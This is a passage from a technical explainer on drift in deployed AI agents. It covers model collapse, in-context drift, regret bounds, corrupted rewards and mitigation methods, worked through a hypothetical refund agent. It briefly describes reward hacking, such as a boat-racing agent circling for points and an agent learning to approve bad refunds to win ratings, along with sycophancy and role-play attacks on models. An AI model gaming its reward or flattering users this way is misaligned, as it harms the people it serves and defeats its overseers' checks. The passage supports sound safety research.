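where w is the distance between the best available model and the real data, and L and α describe the smoothness and curvature of the training objective. (The paper's conclusion prints the condition with 1 in place of ½, which the theorem doesn't support.) If the model can represent the data perfectly, w is 0 and the condition is r < ½, so generated samples may make up at most a third of the training set. With r = ¼, each round keeps at most a third of a small deviation.

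The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. The refund example suggests that it can be far too strict. In that example r is 9, yet each update keeps r/(1 + r) = 0.9 of the deviation, and the same formula gives a contraction for any finite r. They also prove a version for finite samples. It has the form of the basic recurrence, except that the error term contains the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the bound never levels off, though it grows extremely slowly.

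In their experiments, image generators that learned only from their own outputs deteriorated. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. The same kind of model trained on faces was stable only when r was below about 0.5, so the safe proportion depends on the data as well as the method.

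Later work has tested other ways of avoiding collapse. For training on generated data alone, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that with n samples in every round, the expected error in its setting eventually reaches n times its initial value. If the sample size instead doubles every round, the paper's bound keeps the error below twice its initial value, but by the 20th doubling the sample is about a million times its original size. Keeping old data requires fewer new samples. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for linear regression that the error stays bounded on average when the learner keeps all its data, but diverges when each round's data replace the last.

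A little real data may not be enough, however. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of it fail to stop collapse. The basic recurrence suggests one reason. If 1% of the training data is real and the model averages its data, λ is 0.99 and the deviation can reach 100 times the error of a single round. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when hostile users chose which outputs it learned from. For the refund agent, those users would be fraudsters who give five stars to bad refunds.

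Ordinary users can also steer a model, and their preferences may change as they use it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model both processes in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, simulated users choose their favourite generated images, the model trains on those choices, and the users' preferences move slightly towards the model's new output. When the model learned only from chosen images and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training set came from a fixed reference set, both initial preferences led to similar, nearly even proportions of the different kinds of image.

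Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data makes the combined update a contraction. They measure distance as a weighted sum of the change in the model and the change in the users' preferences. Either part may grow in a given round, but the weighted distance from equilibrium always shrinks, so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole system.

The proof doesn't explain the experiment, though. With the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the theorem requires generated images to make up less than about one part in 10 billion of the training set, but the experiment used one part in ten. An equilibrium can also differ noticeably from the reference data. Each of the ten classes made up 10% of that data, but in a run where half the training set was reference data, the four classes that the researchers tracked ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%.

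### Do conversations reach an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues apply the same ideas to in-context drift. They argue that a model's divergence from a reference settles at an equilibrium as a conversation goes on, and that reminders of the goal lower it. In their recurrence, the next turn's KL divergence equals the current one plus a systematic tendency and bounded noise, minus the effect of any reminder.

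In their eight-turn writing task, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, using 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In some runs, reminders at turns 3 and 6 restated the original rules. To find the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, where D is the current divergence. The equilibrium is D = −a/b, where the fitted change is zero, and λ in the basic recurrence is 1 + b.

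| Model | Condition | Slope b | Implied λ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

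Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward, but the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama went up. They read the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back when it gets too high, but pure noise would produce the same pattern. After a six, the next roll of a die is usually lower, though nothing pulls the die back towards the middle. In a long series of this kind of noise, the expected slope is −1 and the line explains half the variation in the changes. Four of the six slopes are between −0.96 and −1.25, and in two of those four cases the line explains 49.4% of the variation.

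The method could also miss a slow upward trend. Suppose the true divergence starts at 15 and rises by 0.1 every turn, with random variation of about 4 around it. Over eight turns, the slope would typically still be near −1 and the estimated equilibrium near 15, but after 200 turns the divergence would be about 35.

With reminders, the smaller Llama has an estimated λ of −1.44. Under the paper's recurrence, a deviation of 1 would become −1.44 on the next turn and about 2.1 on the one after, so the divergence would swing further from 17.6 each turn. The estimate is probably unreliable. Eight turns provide only seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce. The paper also states that these correlations are below −0.7, but two of the six are −0.32 and −0.54.

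The bound is also wrong. It limits the distance from equilibrium to a term that dies away plus (ε − δ)/(1 − λ), where δ is the average strength of the reminders. With ε = 0.02, δ = 0.03 and λ = 0.9, the second term is −0.1, but a distance cannot be negative. The error comes from treating reminders as a reduction in noise. A constant reminder effect of 0.03 would instead lower the equilibrium by 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, and the divergence would still vary by up to 0.2 on either side of the new level.

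Using GPT-4.1 as the reference adds another uncertainty. If the user's requests led both GPT-4.1 and the model under test away from the rules, the divergence between them could stay flat despite the drift.

A second experiment gives better evidence that reminders help. In it, the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average KL divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models. A separate language model scored how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, and the average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. These results show that reminders have an effect, but they don't show that a restoring force acts between reminders.

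A direct test would be to push several copies of a model to different distances from the goal, keep updating them under the same conditions, and see whether they converge. Wei and colleagues come closer to this design by starting runs from two different preferences.

### Settling on a bad objective

Even convincing evidence that an agent's updates had converged would not show that the result was good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to the best one when the model only weakly affects the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when this effect is stronger, the only stable model can be the worst one available.

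Repeated retraining can converge to the model with the greatest loss. Let a model have one parameter θ between −1 and 1, suppose that deploying it makes every data point equal 0.75θ, and let the loss on a data point z be θ²/2 − zθ. Retraining on z sets θ equal to z, so each round replaces θ with 0.75θ and the process converges to 0. But once the data have responded to a model, its loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining doesn't detect this because each round compares models only on the data that the current model produces.

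For the refund agent, the fixed point could be a policy of pursuing high ratings. If the weekly updates contract towards that policy with λ = 0.9, the agent will look steady in every weekly comparison. The contraction will also undo repairs. If an engineer restores the launch policy but leaves the training process unchanged, about half of the repair will be gone after seven updates.

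## What do regret bounds say about drift, and what do they leave out?

Regret adds up the reward an agent loses relative to some alternative, so it can expose a bad policy even when the agent has settled on it and may look steady. The total depends on which alternative is used. Suppose fraudsters target clothing for 26 weeks and then electronics for 26 weeks, and the refund agent has time to investigate only one category a week. It earns 1 for each week it picks the right one. Sticking to either category all year earns 26, and switching at the right moment earns 52. An agent that earns 30 therefore has a regret of −4 against the best fixed choice and 22 against the best sequence.

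Static regret compares the agent with the best single choice in hindsight, and is −4 in this example. Dynamic regret, which is 22, compares the agent with a sequence of choices that may change over time. A guarantee on dynamic regret is stronger than one on static regret because it also covers sequences that never change (*Online Learning*, 2019).

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low in every environment, which *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2021) describes as well known. If the fraudsters made their choice by coin toss each week, any agent would earn 26 on average, while the best sequence of choices would earn 52. Useful results therefore assume some limit on how much the environment changes.

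### Following a moving target

In online convex optimisation, the agent picks a point in each round and then learns the loss that every possible choice would have incurred. The refund agent might pick a cutoff between 0 and 1 and send claims with a higher fraud score to a person. The loss must be convex, which means its graph is bowl-shaped. The path length P is the total distance the comparison sequence moves. If the best cutoff goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and back, P is 0.4.

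Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied an algorithm that moves the point after each round in the direction that would have lowered the last cost. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate the theorem with explicit constants. If no two points are more than 1 apart and the slope of the cost never exceeds 1, the dynamic regret over T rounds against any sequence is at most

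(7/4 + P)/η + ηT/2,

where η is the step size. Large steps help the agent keep up with the target, which lowers the first term, but they also make it overreact to each round, which raises the second. With T = 10,000, P = 10 and η = 0.01, the bound is 1,225. The best step size for this path length, about 0.048, lowers it to 485.

But nobody knows P in advance, so Zhang and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and give more weight to the copies that have done best. The method's regret is of order √(T(1 + P)), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that order. In the same example, their explicit bound is about 840. If P rises to 100, their bound is about 2,300, while the bound for a fixed step of 0.01 exceeds 10,000, the most the agent could lose.

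They also warn against always comparing an agent with the best choice in each round. If the environment is stable but noisy, each week's best cutoff is partly luck, and an agent that changed its cutoff to match would be fitting noise.

### How much to forget

A deployed agent usually learns only the result of the action it took. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) allows the average reward of each action to change at any time but limits the total change. This total is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any action's average reward at that step, and it may not exceed a variation budget V.

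"Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards" shows that, for a fixed number of actions, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps and V limits the total change in expected rewards. The exponents come from a choice about how much old data to forget. The paper's algorithm discards everything it has learned after every n steps and starts again. Learning from scratch adds about √n regret each time, so the T/n restarts add about T/√n in total. Within each block, the agent also relies on data that may be out of date, which adds about nV in total. For T = 10,000 and V = 10, ignoring constants, the sum of the two is near its smallest when n = 100, where each adds about 1,000.

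| Steps between restarts | Cost of relearning | Cost of outdated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 10,000 |

The losses balance when n is (T/V)^(2/3), or 100 steps. The regret is then of order 1,000, or 0.1 per step. If the rewards never changed, the regret would be of order √T, or 100.

If the rewards keep changing at the same rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the average regret stays near 0.1 per step however long the agent learns. This average scales with the cube root of the rate of change, so the rewards would have to change 1,000 times more slowly to cut it by a factor of ten.

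Part of the regret comes from rechecking actions that the agent has stopped using. An agent that refuses every claim from one region cannot find out that those claims have become honest. Zhang (2026) shows in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that this regret remains even when rewards contain very little noise.

### When actions have lasting effects

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which state comes next. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) uses one variation budget for rewards and another for the probabilities of moving between states. If B is the sum of the two budgets, the algorithm's regret grows as B^(1/4)T^(3/4), multiplied by factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter, which is the longest expected time needed to get from any state to any other.

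The extra factors can push the formula's value above the most reward the agent could earn. With T = 10,000, B = 10, three states, two actions and a diameter of 2, the formula gives about 10,500 before constants and logarithms, but the agent could earn at most 10,000.

Forgetting also causes a new problem here, because data from a recent window may mix several versions of the environment. The estimated model can then make some states look far harder to reach than they ever were. Cheung and colleagues correct for this by making the agent more optimistic about which states it can reach.

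Their theorem assumes that the environment changes independently of the agent's policy. This is doubtful for the refund agent, because fraudsters respond to what it approves.

Very different changes can also use the same variation budget. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 while another climbs steadily from 0 to 1. The total variation is 1, and the best action changes once. If the second action instead switches between 0.45 and 0.55 ten times, the total variation is still 1, but the best action changes ten times.

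*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) divides the difficulty of tracking a changing environment into the length of the path the environment follows, how sharply its rate of change varies, and how often two actions nearly tie. The paper's bound on how far the optimal values can move has a term for each. The first term alone would be enough to bound that movement, because the Bellman optimality operator, which defines those values, is a contraction even when actions tie. The other two terms matter more for how hard it is for an agent to keep up.

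They use estimates of all three to adjust a learner's settings as it runs, for example by lowering its learning rate when the environment changes quickly. In four simulated control tasks with noisy drift, this improved average performance over training in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons were with learners whose settings stayed fixed, so they don't show whether the method is better than simple forgetting.

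### Whose drift is bounded?

A small V does not limit how much the agent changes, because V measures only change in the world. In one of Besbes and colleagues' simulations, the rewards of two actions rise and fall in opposite directions, so the better action changes twice. V is only 3, but an agent with low regret has to reverse its policy each time. Even with V = 0, an agent can switch between two equally good actions forever without any regret.

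The gradient method from the cutoff example can also move much further than its target. With a step size of 0.048, it could travel a total of 485 over 10,000 rounds, enough to cross the whole range of cutoffs hundreds of times, while the target moves 10.

Conversely, an agent that never changes its policy has no behavioural drift, but its dynamic regret grows steadily if the best action changes.

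The more serious problem is that V includes changes in the reward signal. If customers gradually start giving higher ratings for bad refunds, an agent trained on ratings must start giving bad refunds to keep its dynamic regret low, which is the drift the shop wants to prevent.

Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, combine a regret bound with an anchor. They study web agents that reuse learned skills after a website has changed. Their analysis covers an idealised planner whose policy multiplies the probabilities of a fixed reference policy by exp(Q/α), then rescales them to add up to 1. Q is an action's estimated value, and α sets how strongly the reference policy anchors the planner. Over K episodes, the planner's regret relative to the best policy with the same anchor is of order K^(2/3)(V + 1)^(1/3).

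The anchor, not the regret bound, limits the policy's movement. If the reference policy approves 1% of ineligible claims and α is 0.5, the planner approves about 7% when approving appears to be worth 1 more than refusing. The guarantee also assumes a finite set of states, a fixed set of actions and a window length chosen with knowledge of V. The method that Chen and colleagues use on real web pages follows the same principles, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

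### Regret against the original objective

To detect goal drift, the shop would have to calculate regret with the original reward r₀, whatever signal it uses in training:

regret against the original objective = the sum over all steps of r₀(best action) − r₀(agent's action).

The best action is the one that r₀ favours in the environment as it is at that step. This lets the policy adapt to new kinds of fraud while the objective stays fixed. (For tasks where actions have lasting effects, long-run values replace the rewards for single steps. Deviation regret, another alternative, compares an agent with altered versions of its own behaviour.)

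A lasting error makes this regret grow in proportion to time. If the original objective is to refuse every ineligible claim and the agent keeps approving 5% of them, its regret is 500 after 10,000 such claims and 5,000 after 100,000. Its regret measured in customer ratings could stay close to zero. If the error rate instead fell as 5% divided by the square root of the number of claims so far, its regret on the original objective would be only about 10 after 10,000 claims.

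A bound like the earlier one also holds for regret. If the training reward differs from r₀ by at most d at each step, regret against r₀ over T steps is at most the regret against the training reward plus 2dT. In the bandit example, with d = 0.01, this bound is about 1,000 + 200 after 10,000 steps. If V stays at 10, the two terms are roughly equal after a million steps, and after that the 2dT term, which comes from the error in the reward, is larger. Further learning lowers the first term's average per step, but the second stays at 0.02 per step.

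*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a possibly corrupted reward but whose regret depends on the true reward. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game collected high rewards by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. A small d doesn't describe such cases, because the observed reward can be at its maximum where the true reward is zero.

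"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, without any assumption about how rewards are corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and it misses in one whatever reward it earns in the other. If the best policy could earn 10,000 and the worst nothing, the agent's regret would be at least 5,000 in one of the two worlds.

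So the shop needs a source of information about r₀ that the corruption cannot affect, such as clerks who check a random sample of decisions. Everitt and colleagues find that richer data of this kind can sometimes solve the problem completely when the corruption comes from systematic sensory errors.

### Charging the agent for changing

Another way to discourage drift is smoothed online learning, which adds a movement penalty to each round's loss, typically in proportion to the distance between the agent's new choice and its last one. In the cutoff example, a penalty of 1 per unit of distance lowers the best step size for the combined bound on regret and movement from 0.048 to 0.028. The most the agent can move falls from 485 to 280, while the bound on its ordinary regret rises from 485 to 560.

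A movement cost works well against switching back and forth between nearly equal actions, because each switch is penalized and gains little, but it works badly against drift in one direction. Suppose the shop deducts 10 from the agent's reward per unit of total variation, and approving 5% of ineligible claims instead of 1% raises the average rating reward by 0.01 per claim. The agent loses 0.4 once when it makes the change and recovers it after 40 claims. Changing back would bring another penalty of 0.4, so the movement cost also discourages correcting the drift.

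Penalizing the agent on every claim for its distance from the launch policy avoids this. At a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, the penalty for the higher approval rate would be 0.02 per claim, twice what the agent gains from that rate. But this penalty, like the limits on KL divergence from the launch policy, also applies to changes that improve the policy.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Ordinary regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit, today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Cheung and colleagues assume a finite diameter, which means the agent can always get back to any state. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption for some of their results, and acknowledge that such assumptions typically fail outside bandits and toy problems. For example, the refund agent can't undo sending a customer's bank details to a stranger.

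*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Suppose one action earns 1 per step, while another leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has an expected regret of about 5,000 or more in at least one of them. Agents normally learn by trying both actions, but here that guarantees falling into the trap.

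Many theorems avoid this problem by dividing time into episodes. Either the environment resets after each episode, or regret is measured from whatever state the agent's earlier mistakes left it in. In the second case, an agent can ruin its prospects in the first episode and still have low regret in all the others. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for general environments of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. If one of two actions is fatal and an agent chooses between them at random on 1% of steps, it has a 99.3% chance of taking the fatal action within 1,000 steps.

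The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that some risk remains even with an excellent design. Its example is an agent that correctly learns what people would want on reflection. Since such an agent can learn almost any objective from the right evidence, some sequence of observations would convince it that people would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory so that it holds a record of exactly those observations. The probability is tiny but not zero, so nobody can prove that the agent will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. The agent may still be safe asymptotically (in the long run), because the share of flipped bits settles at a low rate that a competent learner could handle.

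The post accepts the risk from cosmic rays and asks what kind of guarantee researchers should aim for. Asymptotic safety is a weak guarantee, since an agent could act at random for its first million steps and still satisfy it. One commenter suggested an alternative that also doesn't require probability 1, a bound on the probability that the agent is still far from optimal after a given time.

Another reply cited delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. In Kosoy's version, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates the decision. It updates its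 beliefs on everything it observes and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

The theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. With a discount factor of γ, regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 10,000 steps, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10.

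But the omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who chooses optimally at least 10% of the time, and little loss from ordinary errors, they multiply the regret bound by about 86 and by an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps.

Even an informative bound would allow some risk of disaster, because it limits only the expected loss. An expected loss of 10% of the achievable reward could come from a 10% chance of losing all of it at the first step.

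The assumption about the advisor is the most demanding. Human clerks sometimes make irreversible mistakes, and an agent limited to actions they might take cannot use a good strategy that none of them would try. In the comments on the post, the commenter who proposed the method described a generalisation that allows the advisor a small probability of disaster. Commenters also disagreed about whether an agent in the real world could usually recover from a mistake.

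Kosoy's theorem also assumes the same reward function under every hypothesis, so it protects the agent from traps in its environment but not from pursuing the wrong objective. The generalisation in the discussion also counts a state as a disaster if someone has compromised the rewards or the advice. To cover gradual value drift, the same commenter suggested limiting how far the agent's policy may diverge from the advisor's, but offered no proof.

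## Which methods limit drift in practice, and what do they cost?

Kosoy's agent avoids traps by handing decisions to an advisor, but engineers who retrain deployed models mostly rely on simpler methods. Many of these come from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They preserve a model's earlier behaviour, so they limit behavioural drift directly and goal drift only where the two occur together.

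### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier training into each new round. The shop did this when it trained its agent on one clerk decision for every nine of the agent's own. Training on the old examples keeps moving the weights towards settings that still work for old cases.

*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) compared replay with several alternatives in image recognition. The models learned the 200 categories of the ImageNet-R dataset over 100 tasks, two categories per task. Forgetting here means the average drop from a model's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy on that task at the end.

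| Method | Accuracy after 100 tasks | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7% | 60.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.6% | 58.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.4% | 67.3 |
| Replay of 2,000 examples | 62.9% | 25.7 |
| STABLE | 73.1% | 10.2 |
| STABLE with replay | 75.8% | 7.7 |
| Training on all tasks together | 79.9% | – |

Guessing would score 0.5%, so the unprotected model retained almost nothing. Replay alone recovered most of the loss, but it requires storage and more training time. If half of every batch is old examples, the model trains on half as many new ones for the same computation. The shop also has to keep customers' claims for as long as it wants to replay them.

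### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old data once a task is over. It estimates the importance Fᵢ of each weight, roughly how strongly the model's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in that weight. Later training then adds a penalty of

(c/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the weight's old value and c sets the strength. With c = 1, moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.01 costs 0.005, the same as moving a weight of importance 1 by 0.1. For small changes, the sum approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. (Learning without forgetting, also in the table, penalises changes in the predictions themselves.)

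In Li and colleagues' test, elastic weight consolidation reached 60.0% accuracy when the same categories were split into 10 tasks, but did no better than guessing with 100 tasks. These results are baselines in a paper that proposes a rival method, so more careful tuning might have improved them.

A separate reason to doubt weight penalties is that weight changes predict forgetting less well than output changes do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that weight changes in a small network explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, or 58% when weighted by importance, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs explained 96%. Some networks forgot little after their weights changed a lot, and others forgot after a small change. A penalty on weight changes therefore restricts some harmless learning and allows some harmful changes.

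### A budget for movement

STABLE limits the total distance the weights can move during each task. It stores a copy of the weights when a task ends and sets a limit on how far they may move from that copy during the next task. During training, the optimiser pulls the weights back towards the copy. This pull strengthens while the weights are over the limit and weakens once they are back within it. The timing of the pull matters because much forgetting happens in the first steps after a switch to a new task.

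The method relies on a bound on how much a prediction's margin can shrink. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of its closest rival. Suppose that, near the stored weights, no score changes by more than C per unit of distance. Moving the weights a distance d can then lower the right answer's score by at most Cd and raise a rival's by at most Cd, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Cd. With C = 0.5 and d = 0.2 (about the budget in one of the runs), the margin shrinks by at most 0.2, so any correct prediction with a margin above 0.2 stays correct.

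C has to hold for every possible input, and nobody knows its value. Li and colleagues estimated it from their own training runs and found that the bound held at other steps of the same runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the bound holds elsewhere. The theorem covers classifiers that compare an image's internal representation with one for each category, but not language models that write text. All the experiments trained small add-on modules for frozen vision models.

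Tests of a constant pull show the loss of learning most clearly. On a second dataset with 50 tasks, making the pull ten times stronger cut forgetting from 56 points to 11 and raised accuracy from 36% to 56%. Another tenfold increase left forgetting at 11 points but lowered accuracy to 52%, presumably because the model could no longer learn the new tasks as well. STABLE reached 62%. The constant that worked best on this dataset also did badly on ImageNet-R, with 39% accuracy.

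STABLE's main weakness for limiting long-term drift is that it replaces the stored copy after every task. A budget of 0.2 per task allows a total movement of about 20 over 100 tasks, so the theorem barely limits the distance from the first version. In practice, forgetting grew more slowly over time in the most closely examined run, from 4.2 points after 10 tasks to 8.6 after 50 and 9.9 after 100. But those tasks only added new categories, whereas customer ratings may push the same decision in the same direction every week.

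### Staying close in behaviour

A KL penalty constrains a model's outputs instead of its weights. It lowers the training reward by β times the model's divergence from a fixed copy, which keeps the model close to that copy, much as the reference policy constrained Chen and colleagues' planner. At the planner's setting of β = 0.5, the probability of an action with a reward 1 higher than the alternative's rose from 1% to only 7%. With β = 0.1, it would rise to 99.6%, whether the action was a useful new skill or a bad habit.

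Shenfeld and colleagues found that the training method affects this divergence even without a penalty. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies answers it is given, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and earns a reward for correct ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills they already had.

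Models trained by reinforcement learning kept their older skills almost intact as they learned the new task, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost older skills as they improved. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older skills. The divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models. This makes it a convenient warning sign, because it can be measured without listing the old skills.

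On the science questions, training the model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training it on both correct and wrong answers, all from outside sources, did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time and correctly the other 50%, using one wording 40% of the time and another 10%. If it learns only from its own correct answers, the two wordings end up at 80% and 20%, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.69. If it copies a person who always uses the rarer wording, the divergence is 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers this way gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. When they trained a small network on supervised labels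 chosen to be as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation, and the model has to produce a good answer before it can learn from one, which could take 10,000 attempts if good answers are rare. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models.

Among the policies that earn the highest reward, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the launch version. This protects the refund agent less than it seems to, because if the reward is customer ratings, those policies all approve bad refunds. The agent could learn to approve them while keeping its arithmetic and product knowledge, so a broad set of ability tests would not detect the change.

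### Finding and steering a trait

Engineers use persona vectors, which a team including Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, to look for a shift inside the network. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, engineers collect one set of answers that show the trait and another set that don't. They record the network's internal activations for each answer, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, a direction in the space of activations.

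The shop can watch for drift by giving every new version the same prompts and measuring how far its average activation lies along the sycophancy direction. Suppose the launch version's reading is 2.0, and harmless retraining typically moves it by 0.1. A reading of 2.6 would be a reason to investigate, even if the agent's answers still looked normal. Sycophancy is a sensible trait to watch because the agent may be learning to please customers.

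Engineers can also use the vector to limit the shift. In preventative steering, they add it to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. If the training data favour sycophantic answers, the added vector already supplies the sycophancy, so the weights need to change less to fit the data.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three small models from 2024. Training on data full of a trait raised the models' scores for that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest steering reduced the sycophancy score to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. Scores for hallucination (making things up) stayed at 70% or more in all three models.

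Changing the steering had little effect on general knowledge, with scores on a standard test varying by at most 2.1 points. Its effect on safety depended on the trait. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61–91% to 4–22%. Much of this improvement may have come from restoring the models' refusals, which training on hallucinations seems to have weakened.

Steering away from sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, but compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on that second test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Still, teams that steer an agent away from sycophancy need to test its refusals separately.

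Retraining might also change what the vector measures. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, because it found that vectors from very early in the training of the language model Apertus-8B still steered the finished chat model. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure cannot extract some traits at all, and it leaves open whether a model's map of traits survives fine-tuning. The shop could extract the vector again from each new version and check that it still points in nearly the same direction as the original.

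### Holding a model to its default persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its ordinary helpful character as a whole. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Each model's axis runs from the average across these roles to its activations when it answers as itself.

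In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message, not on its earlier position. Lu and colleagues also put models into a role and then asked them a harmful question. Models further from the Assistant end tended to give more harmful answers, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

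Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 along the axis to an activation at 3 and leaves an activation at 6 unchanged. They applied this in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

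This method seems to have smaller downsides than most of the others, but Lu and colleagues used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the improvement might be smaller on new attacks. The attacks originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. If attacks on a model succeeded 80% of the time, a 60% reduction would still let them succeed 32% of the time.

Capping also addresses in-context drift, not update drift. After retraining, engineers would have to check the axis again, as with any persona vector. Even a perfect cap might not prevent the refund agent's problem, because an agent that pays bad claims to earn high ratings can remain a polite and helpful assistant.

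### A release procedure for the refund agent

None of these methods is reliable enough to replace testing, so the shop tests every version before release. Before launch, it sets aside a fixed probe set of 4,000 ineligible and 4,000 valid claims, and writes down two limits on the rate of wrongful approvals. It will hold back any version whose rate is more than 1 percentage point above last week's or more than 1.5 points above the launch version's. The same limits apply to refusals of valid claims, so that an agent can't pass by refusing every claim.

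If nothing has changed and the true rate is 1%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so chance alone will almost never break either limit. A rise in the sycophancy reading prompts an investigation but doesn't block a release, because the reading may be wrong after retraining.

Here is how the first five weeks might go, with invented results for the ineligible claims.

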